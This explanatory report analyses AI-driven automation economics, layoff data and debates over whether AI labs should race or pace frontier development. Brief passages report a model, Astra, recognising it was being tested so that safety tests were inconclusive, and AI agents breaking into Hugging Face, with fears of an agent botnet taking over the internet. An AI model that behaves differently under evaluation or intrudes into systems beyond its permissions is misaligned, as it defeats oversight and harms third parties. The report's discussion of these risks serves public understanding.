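Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's product. A displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost pay through a new job or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the product by

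ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The employers all sell the same amount at the same price, so each bears an equal part of this loss, ℓ/N. An employer that automates one more task gains s, pays kα and loses ℓ/N in sales. It stops when these cancel out, which gives

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

The rivals' choices do not appear in this formula, so it describes a dominant strategy. Employers deciding together would count the whole loss ℓ and choose

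α = (s − ℓ) / k

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both shares lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so each automated task saves 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the product and recover 30 percent of lost pay, so the spending lost per automated task, ℓ, is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If k is 1 and there are five employers, each counts only its one-fifth share of that loss, 0.07, and automates 63 percent of its tasks. Their joint profit would be highest if each automated 35 percent.

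| Employers | Tasks automated | Profit gained, as a share of the original wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 53% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 63% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 68% | 0.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% |

More competitors widen the gap because each employer bears a smaller share of the sales lost when the workers it replaces spend less. With very many employers, lost sales and integration costs cancel out all their savings on wages. Workers lose more, with their total income, including what displaced workers recover, falling to 76 percent of its original level when employers automate 35 percent of tasks and to 56 percent when they automate 63 percent.

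If integration were free, the employers could end up worse off than if they had never automated. Suppose k is 0 and AI costs 0.8, so it saves 0.2 per task. Each of the five employers would still automate everything, because the 0.2 it saves on each task is more than the 0.07 it loses in its own sales. Together they would lose 0.35 in sales for every 0.2 they saved. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises when AI is only slightly cheaper than people.

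Whether better AI widens the gap between how much employers automate and the joint optimum depends on how the AI improves. If the cost of AI falls from 0.3 to 0.1, employers automate 83 percent of tasks instead of 63 percent, but the joint optimum also rises by 20 percentage points, so the gap stays at 28 points.

More productive AI widens the gap between how much employers automate and the joint optimum, because an employer that produces more than its rivals takes sales from them. Suppose AI produces 10 percent more per task than a worker, and customers originally spent 1.1 per task. Each employer then automates 69 percent of its tasks, but none gains market share because all of them do the same. The joint optimum stays at 35 percent because extra output only lowers the price in this model.

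### Why the model favors a tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies. The table applies their formulas to the example with five employers.

| Policy | Tasks automated | Best for joint profit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% | 28 points |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% | 28 points |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% | 28 points |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 points |
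| Retraining raises recovered pay from 30 to 50 percent | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Four of the five employers agree to hold back | 42% (members) | 35% | 7 points |
| Tax of 0.28 per automated task | 35% | 35% | None |

A universal basic income pays employed and unemployed people the same amount, so replacing a worker still removes as much spending as before. A tax on profits takes the same share of every plan's profit, so it doesn't change which plan is most profitable. Profit-sharing returns some money to customers, but not enough. Retraining reduces the gap but also makes more automation worthwhile.

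An agreement among employers to limit automation would work if everyone joined and kept to it, but each member would earn more by leaving. In the pacing models, AI companies could discourage cheating by threatening to speed up again. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect such threats to work poorly among ordinary employers, because there are many employers, they cannot see how much their rivals automate, and automation is hard to reverse.

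The tax charges each employer for the 0.28 of lost spending that falls on its rivals. If the government spent the revenue on retraining, displaced workers would recover more of their pay and the tax needed would be smaller. But the tax would be hard to administer. Officials would have to decide what counts as an automated task, and a new company that had never hired anyone for the work might seem to have replaced nobody. Employers could also move the work abroad.

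Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each policy only by whether it corrects the loss of demand, and they acknowledge that a full comparison would include other costs and benefits. The right size of the tax depends on ℓ, which no one has measured for AI. If displaced workers ended up in better-paid jobs, ℓ would be negative, and by the same reasoning the right policy would be a subsidy.

### Whether lost wages mean lost sales

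The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product. If they spent half, each of the five employers would automate 58 percent of its tasks instead of 63, so the gap within that industry would remain large. But owners' spending elsewhere supports businesses and jobs. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a critique of a similar scenario from Citrini Research, Albrecht (2026) points out that every dollar of output is income for someone. Owners spend part of their income and save the rest, and their savings pay for investments such as data centers.

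*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates how much of the lost demand this could replace. In one calibration, each dollar of extra profit from AI comes with a loss of 2.5 cents among the workers most exposed to it. Demand from investors and other workers offsets 2.1 cents, or 86 percent of the loss. The remaining shortfall would be about 0.04 percent of GDP even if these extra profits reached 10 percent of GDP. Owners seem to be spending some of their gains. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that rising AI stocks added about 0.4 percentage points to American consumer spending growth over a year.

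The example also depends heavily on what displaced workers earn next. If they recover 90 percent of their pay instead of 30 percent, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 4. If an industry's output stays the same, replacing a worker with AI that costs 0.3 is a net gain for society only if the worker's new activity is worth more than 0.3 plus the integration cost.

Workers displaced by past waves of automation have usually lost earnings for years. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs* reports that people who lost AI-exposed jobs from 2025 onward searched for about a month longer than other laid-off workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The survey had no question about whether AI had caused the layoff, so Goldman inferred this from each worker's occupation and industry and from whether the employer had eliminated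 the position.

New jobs may also take longer to appear in the statistics. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that payroll data record cuts at existing companies promptly but jobs at new companies late. Through the first quarter of 2026, they found no relationship between an industry's exposure to language models and either job creation or job losses. They acknowledge that this result fits their theory but would also be expected if AI had no effect on payrolls.

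Falling prices complicate the model's conclusion that competing employers automate too much. Employers in the basic version always produce the same amount, so when spending falls, the price drops until everything sells. The revenue employers lose therefore becomes a discount for whoever is still buying. If customers originally spent 1.1 per task, the price is about 10 percent lower when employers automate 63 percent of tasks than when they automate 35 percent. Workers' total income is 26 percent lower, and a 10 percent discount on half of what they buy would not make up for that. But people with secure jobs gain from the lower price, and the model leaves this out because it measures welfare in money. Employers who jointly limited automation would keep prices up, much as firms do when they agree to end a price war.

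Lower prices can also increase sales and create work. Albrecht gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers increased. This benefit depends on AI suppliers passing on their own savings. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, find that displaced workers can face lower real wages when AI is cheap and be harmed again if suppliers use their market power to raise its price.

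The example assumes that workers spend half their income on their own industry's product, a share far too high for most industries. Call-center workers, for example, spend almost nothing on call centers. If the share is 2 percent, the gap in the example shrinks from 28 points to about one. Landlords, supermarkets and other businesses lose the rest of the spending, which is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their single-industry model understates the problem.

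But the claim about competition is weaker if the lost spending is spread across many industries. A monopolist whose workers spend most of their money in other industries would also automate too much, and an agreement within one industry would hardly help. The objections about owners' spending and new jobs are also stronger across the whole economy, because money that leaves one industry can still support another. The trap is therefore most plausible where displaced workers bought a large share of local services and the owners live elsewhere.

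### When automation depends on what others do

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models such a place, with many service industries and wages that can fall. An employer that keeps a full team earns more from each extra dollar of local demand, because people can customize and check the work, but an employer that automates has a smaller payroll to cover when business is slow.

Suppose a full team costs an employer 1 and AI can replace 55 percent of it. Keeping the full team then costs 0.55 more than automating, but earns an extra 0.3 for each unit of local spending. Workers spend half their wages locally. If every employer keeps its team, local spending is 2 and a full team earns an extra 0.6, so keeping it is more profitable. If every employer automates, local spending falls to about 1.7 and a full team would earn only an extra 0.52, so automating is more profitable.

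This is a stag hunt, whereas automation in *The AI Layoff Trap* is a dominant strategy. Employers may automate because they expect others to, and temporary support for keeping staff could move the whole town to the better outcome. Lower wages make full teams more affordable but also reduce workers' spending, so they don't always prevent the bad outcome. The argument applies only to services where people add something customers will pay for.

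A recession could start the same process. According to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026), Goldman Sachs warned in October that employers facing weak demand might automate faster to cut labor costs. The bank expects AI to displace about 9 percent of American workers over a decade, or 0.9 percent a year if spread evenly. Even if those workers recovered only 30 percent of their pay, the loss would be about 0.6 percent of total wages each year. The economy could probably absorb that, but not so easily if most of the displacement came in one recession.

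### Other reasons automation could go too far

Automation could be excessive even if employers lost no sales. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2023) models an economy in which displaced workers take a long time to move to new occupations and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Employers in the model ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate.

Suppose an automation project costs workers 10 this year and brings them 11 next year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, next year's gain is worth about 10.5 today, so the project looks worthwhile. But a worker who can't borrow might need money so badly this year that 1.30 next year is worth only 1 now. The gain is then worth about 8.5 to that worker, which is less than the loss of 10. Slowing automation would leave fewer people short of money at the same time.

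Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the best policy would slow automation considerably and raise welfare by 4 percent. Slowing automation would still bring important gains if the government provided generous social insurance. Their argument does not depend on competition, so it would apply to a single employer too. It supports a temporary tax on automation, because younger people can choose less exposed occupations.

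Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo worry about automation that replaces workers without making production much cheaper, which they call "so-so automation." Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019) contrasts it with the assembly line, which created new jobs for line workers, machinists and engineers. If an automated phone system costs 95 cents for every dollar of wages it replaces, the company saves only five cents, so customers get little benefit and there is little new spending to create jobs elsewhere. Employers are also most likely to fall into the prisoner's dilemma described earlier with this kind of automation, because the savings are so small.

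Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that employers may target automation at the jobs of workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 in another job, and AI can do the work for $25. The employer saves $5, but society spends $25 to free up labor worth $20. Acemoglu still expects modest job losses. He puts AI's net effect at less than 2 to 4 percent of jobs over five years, according to IBTimes UK, and says investment focuses too much on replacing workers instead of helping them.

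These arguments support different policies. Better loans or benefits would help workers who can't borrow, though Beraja and Zorzi doubt that this would be enough. Better loans or benefits would do little about an automated phone system that barely saves money.

### The case that employers are too slow

Employers could also be adopting AI too slowly. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports OECD findings from nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. In most of the OECD and G20 countries, 60 to 75 percent of adults used generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10 percent used it for work daily. The OECD estimates that current adoption could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if companies reorganized their work to use it well. Over ten years, that would raise output by about 2 to 6 percent.

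When a company works out how to use AI, its competitors can copy the idea or hire its staff. Since it cannot charge them for what they learn, it may experiment too little. Small companies are falling behind in adopting AI, and the gap between companies with fewer than 50 employees and those with at least 250 grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025.

But low use does not prove that adoption is too slow, because a company that waits when a tool does not yet pay for itself may be making the right decision. *AI impact on employment 2026*, a report by De Lima, Johnston and Malin for S&P Global, found that companies expected only 46 percent of the AI projects they had launched in the past year to earn a positive return within 12 months. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower found that high costs and a lack of expertise were common obstacles to adoption.

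Some of the optimism comes from people who profit from AI adoption. Fortune (2026) reports that David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy." The worries about too little AI use and too much automation are also compatible, since a small accounting firm may use AI too little to help its staff while a large call center replaces too many people with it.

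### What the employment data measure

AI's measured effect on total employment is still small. The US unemployment rate was 4 percent in November 2026. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports 181,000 new claims for unemployment benefits in one week, the fewest since 1969, although the Thanksgiving holiday lowered the number somewhat. However, employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added that month. None of these figures isolates AI's effect from other influences on employment.

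Earlier in 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI reduced monthly job growth by about 25,000 where it replaced workers and raised it by about 9,000 where it helped them. The net loss of 16,000 jobs a month adds up to 192,000 a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of American jobs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a lower estimate of 11,000 a month, as of June.

Some groups have fared much worse. American call-center employment is 39 percent below its earlier trend, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August Stanford study which found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than expected. The researchers linked the shortfall mainly to reduced hiring, which layoff figures don't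 count.

Building data centers has created jobs in the meantime. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to them is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few suit people laid off from work such as graphic design.

Company surveys do not show widespread replacement either. In 2026, the OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 11 countries. Over the previous year, 11 percent of those using AI had reduced their staff, compared with 12 percent of those not using it. Another 39 percent of AI users had increased their staff, but growing companies may be more likely to buy AI, so the survey does not show that AI protects jobs.

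Surveys disagree about whether AI will lead employers to add or cut staff. In the OECD survey, 19 percent of employers using AI expected it to increase their staff over the next year and 9 percent expected a decrease, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*. De Lima and colleagues found that the share of companies reporting job cuts from AI over the past year exceeded the share reporting increases by 5 percentage points. For the coming year, the share expecting cuts was 2 points higher than the share expecting increases. In the survey described in BABL AI's *New International Survey Finds 70% of Firms Using AI*, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, with 0.8 percent more output and 0.7 percent fewer employees. They therefore expected to use about half the productivity gain to increase output, a possibility that the basic model in *The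 AI Layoff Trap* rules out.

### How employers explain layoffs

Employers blame AI for far more layoffs than they did a year ago. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. ConsumerAffairs' *Here’s why it’s so hard to find a job* (2025) reports the firm's 2025 figures, and Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) report those for 2026.

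| January to November | All announced cuts | Cuts employers blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The number of job cuts blamed on AI more than doubled while total cuts fell by 41 percent. The monthly number varied widely, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI was still useful in October, so these changes probably reflect the timing of a few large announcements and which explanations companies preferred. But the cuts spread beyond technology companies in November, when Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate both linked large reductions to AI.

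Executives have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI, because doing so makes the cuts sound like progress instead of a response to poor results. Block, a payments company, cut about 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its chief executive said AI had made smaller teams more effective. Tom's Hardware's *AI creates jobs, data from bank survey shows* (2026) notes that Block's shares had fallen 35 percent since October and that the company was heavily exposed to a fall in Bitcoin. The shares rose more than 20 percent in the days after the announcement. AI may have helped Block work with fewer people, but the company's explanation alone is not enough to determine how many of the jobs would have survived without AI.

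Employers in the OECD survey reported a smaller role for AI in job cuts. Among AI users that had cut staff, only 9 percent said AI played a major role, and another 24 percent said it played a minor one. Those reporting a major role made up about 1 percent of all employers using AI.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall as mass layoffs spread, although they acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough for this test. Profits could also fall because competition forces employers to pass their savings on to customers. A more direct test would compare towns where large employers had automated with similar towns where they had not. If shops and restaurants lost much more business in the first group, and new jobs did not soon replace the missing wages, the demand loss that the model depends on would be real.

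## Whether a careful developer should stay in the race

An employer that holds back from automation mainly gives up profit, but a developer that drops out of the AI race also gives up influence over a technology it may consider dangerous. Many people at AI labs give this loss of influence as their reason for staying. They argue that someone will build powerful AI whatever they do, that the outcome will be safer if a careful developer is at the front, and that staying there requires speed.

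In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has therefore tried to build carefully, succeed commercially and get other companies to compete on safety. Amodei no longer thinks this is enough, and he wants the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

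### What would have to be true

The argument for joining the race depends on how likely the careful lab is to lead, how much safer AI would be if it led, and how much its precautions would spread to rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the lab stays out. If the lab joins, it has a one-in-three chance of leading, and the risk is only 10 percent if it leads. Joining then lowers the total risk by a third of 10 percentage points, or about 3.3 points. Rivals may also copy its precautions. If that lowers the risk by 2 points when a rival leads, which happens two-thirds of the time, the total risk falls by about another 1.3 points.

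The lab's presence may also make everyone hurry. If the hurry adds d points of risk whoever leads, joining makes the world safer only if

d < q(R − c) + (1 − q)b

Here q is the lab's chance of leading, R is the risk without it, c is the risk if it leads and b is the improvement in its rivals. In the example the right-hand side is 4.7. The total risk falls to about 18.3 percent if the hurry adds 3 points and rises to about 21.3 percent if it adds 6. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real lab.

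### Whether someone else would build it anyway

If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX and several Chinese developers would keep developing AI. So the first premise is true of any single lab, but it doesn't establish when powerful AI would arrive.

Amodei now thinks the timing matters a great deal. He believes a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a competitor that brings those capabilities forward by six months does real harm, even if somebody else would have built them later.

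The premise that someone will build it anyway is also partly self-fulfilling. If five labs each continue because the other four will, their own decisions help make it true. The five could change this together, though none could do so by leaving alone.

### Whether a careful lab speeds up its rivals

Amodei admits in his November essay that being ahead accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy anyway, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In Gan's model, adding a third lab raises the risk by 22 points, far more than the benefit in the example above, although the model starts from a very pessimistic scenario.

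Amodei says in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still encourage good practice, though less powerfully. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this point against him, arguing that if a lab can raise standards from second place, it has less excuse for pushing the frontier forward, because pushing it encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety.

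The best reply is that a leader can use its lead to work on safety. A lab that is six months ahead can pause for six months and still be level with its rivals, while a lab in second place would fall further behind by pausing. This reply works only if the leader actually uses its lead this way, and so far Anthropic's longest announced delay to a training run is about six weeks.

### Whether rivals copy good practice

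Amodei calls his alternative a "race to the top." Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can use, wins recruits and customers with responsible practices, and reports risks in enough detail for the public to demand better. Its rivals then have a commercial reason to match its practices.

On September 12, for example, Amodei published his first pacing essay, which committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and check its safety practices. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman endorsed the essay two and a half hours later. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators.

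International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Anthropic said its evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk teams. But Mowshowitz finds that the labs have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators could stay independent. He argues that if they earn a fifth as much as the lab employees they sit beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the lab, and that the money to pay them equally would come from people with a stake in the lab's success. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. He thinks a closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting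 firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a strong reason not to offend Anthropic.

Rivals do copy one another, but embedding evaluators slows a lab very little. It is much less certain that they would copy a more burdensome measure, such as a six-month delay. They can also copy a rival that backs away from a commitment, as GovAI feared they would when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

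### Whether caution survives the pressure

The most public challenge to this strategy came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives."

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon considered the labs' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He said Anthropic's staff understand the risks but feel they have to race because someone less careful might otherwise win. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" and said people shouldn't settle it in a company's internal chats.

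Jacob Coxon later told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried that it would cut corners as the pressure grew, and that people were using an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his account is weak evidence that the company had already behaved badly. But it is hard to dismiss as marketing, because he left before earning any shares.

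The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, may be more damaging to the argument for staying. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

A careful lab makes the outcome safer only if it knows how to make its systems safer. Suppose the risk in the example above is 18 percent, rather than 10, when the careful lab leads. Its presence then lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points, before counting the risk added by the extra hurry, and more than half of that reduction comes from rivals copying it.

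A lab may also release a model when its tests are inconclusive. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra recognized about half the time that it was in a test, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe. OpenAI had made an expensive pause before the release, but it still released the model. Investors add to this pressure. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's listing.

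### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

In a 2015 email later made public in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that AI was almost certainly coming and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-minded company. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023 and argued that an AI built to seek the truth would be safer. Distrust of other developers therefore helped create three of today's main competitors.

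Suppose one lab exists and three more consider entering the race, one after another. Each newcomer believes that its own AI would carry a 10 percent risk and every other lab's a 20 percent risk. If all labs are equally likely to lead, the first newcomer expects to lower the overall risk by 5 percentage points, the second by 3.3 and the third by 2.5. Each knows that entering will also add 2 points by making the others hurry, but it still expects to make the world safer, so all three enter. If all four labs are equally careful, with a 20 percent risk each before the effect of hurrying, the total rises to 26 percent.

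Founders who doubt their own caution are more likely to stay out of the race, so those who join probably overestimate it on average. Some labs may still be right about how careful they are, because labs do differ in what they test and publish. But a lab's opinion of itself is poor evidence, and the case for staying is much stronger if outsiders who can compare the labs share that opinion.

### The employees' letter

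On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The signatories warned that automated research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later, under rules that bind every company and with some way to verify compliance. They did not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out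 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman told Axios that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The companies' positions had differed somewhat in June, when Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause and OpenAI insisted that no single lab should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The letter's request for the government to develop tools satisfied both companies.

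Most employees did not sign the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX's AI division was notably absent. But many of the most senior researchers signed, and people can have reasons other than disagreement for not signing a public letter.

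Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, complained that the letter was too soft. He compared AI to a bridge with a 2 to 20 percent chance of disaster according to some engineers and more than 90 percent according to others, and said officials would close such a bridge immediately. Mowshowitz agrees that the danger is worse than the letter suggests, but thinks the mild wording let people with very different views sign it.

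### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

In September, Amodei went further than the letter. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every lab to act as if the incident had been its own.

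By pacing, Amodei does not mean a halt. He wants labs to take enough time to align and protect each model, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
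3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Evaluators make it possible to verify a slowdown, but admitting them does not by itself slow a lab down. The company began to limit its own speed only in late November, when Amodei also proposed legislation.

Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay within nine hours, but they supported different things. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Labs could still use those capabilities to build the next model, which is what worries Amodei most. Musk also earns money from Anthropic's growth because he supplies some of its computing power.

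Altman agreed on the need for pacing. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he wrote the next day that companies could start work on shared safety standards without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he linked the essay to his July proposal for a standards body, which would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

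None of these replies included a speed limit or a date. Amodei also wants more time than he thinks is available. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He hopes for a year or two, but released Chinese models are only months behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants an immediate pause followed by an attempt at an international deal.

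### Whether incumbents want protection

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), written from a very different political position, calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

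The suspicion has a long history in economics. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's current annual revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. The law could remove a future competitor while barely affecting Anthropic.

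A speed limit on AI development constrains the leaders first and gives followers time to catch up. But the leaders could also profit from it at their customers' expense, by training new models less often and selling the old ones for longer.

O'Callahan (2026), who signed the employees' letter, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he believes every signatory he knows is sincere. He suspects that some critics prefer to believe in ulterior motives because the alternative is disturbing. Coxon's decision to leave without his shares also suggests that the fear is real. But a sincere executive can still propose a rule that protects the company. Critics can judge the rule more easily than the motive, by checking whether it exempts small developers, leaves companies free to compete on price and puts someone the labs don't pay in charge of enforcing it.

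### An executive's four options

The table compares the choices open to an executive who thinks AI is dangerous.

| Option | Effect on the company | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | Keeps its customers, investors and influence | Falls only if the lab is much safer than its rivals or they copy it |
| Slow down alone | Loses some of its lead, and customers if the delay is long | Probably falls a little, unless rivals speed up in response |
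| Slow down if others do | Loses little, because its rivals slow down too | Falls most if enough rivals join and can check on one another |
| Leave | Loses the business | Depends on who takes over its staff and chips |

The third option looks better than the first on almost any view of the danger, because a developer loses little by offering to slow down if rivals refuse. For the same reason, a vague offer means little. An executive who promises to pause if every competitor does lets the least cautious one veto the pause. A more useful offer would name the companies that have to join, the limit they would accept and the evidence that would show compliance. The state legislators behind three AI safety laws made a similar request in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), which called on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

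An executive can also slow down a little alone while asking rivals to join, as Anthropic did in November.

Leaving is harder to assess. If a whole company closed, its rivals would hire many of its researchers and rent its chips, so the industry might slow less than the loss of a leading lab suggests. If only the chief executive left, the effect would depend on the successor. A researcher is easier to replace, but can speak more freely after leaving. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, although Amodei may already have been planning it.

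An executive who stays in the race needs to decide in advance what would justify stopping. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. Anthropic's head of alignment science says it has no plan yet for superintelligence, so the company could say which results it needs before going further, and by what stage of development it needs them. Without such a condition, the argument for staying in the race would justify continuing however dangerous the technology turned out to be.

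## What governments give up by slowing the race or letting it run

A government can slow down every company in its territory, while an executive can slow down only one. It also has to work out what the public would gain and lose from a delay, which most of the racing models leave out.

### What a year of delay costs

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) studies how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year that people use it, and each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption is an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain from another year of AI. People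 should keep using it until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times consumption, when the expected loss equals the gain.

How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the expected loss from extinction starts at 12 percent, and they should not use the AI at all with either value of γ.

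Jones also considers a single choice between adopting AI and doing without it forever. The table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting to adopt it.

| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI makes consumption unlimited | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

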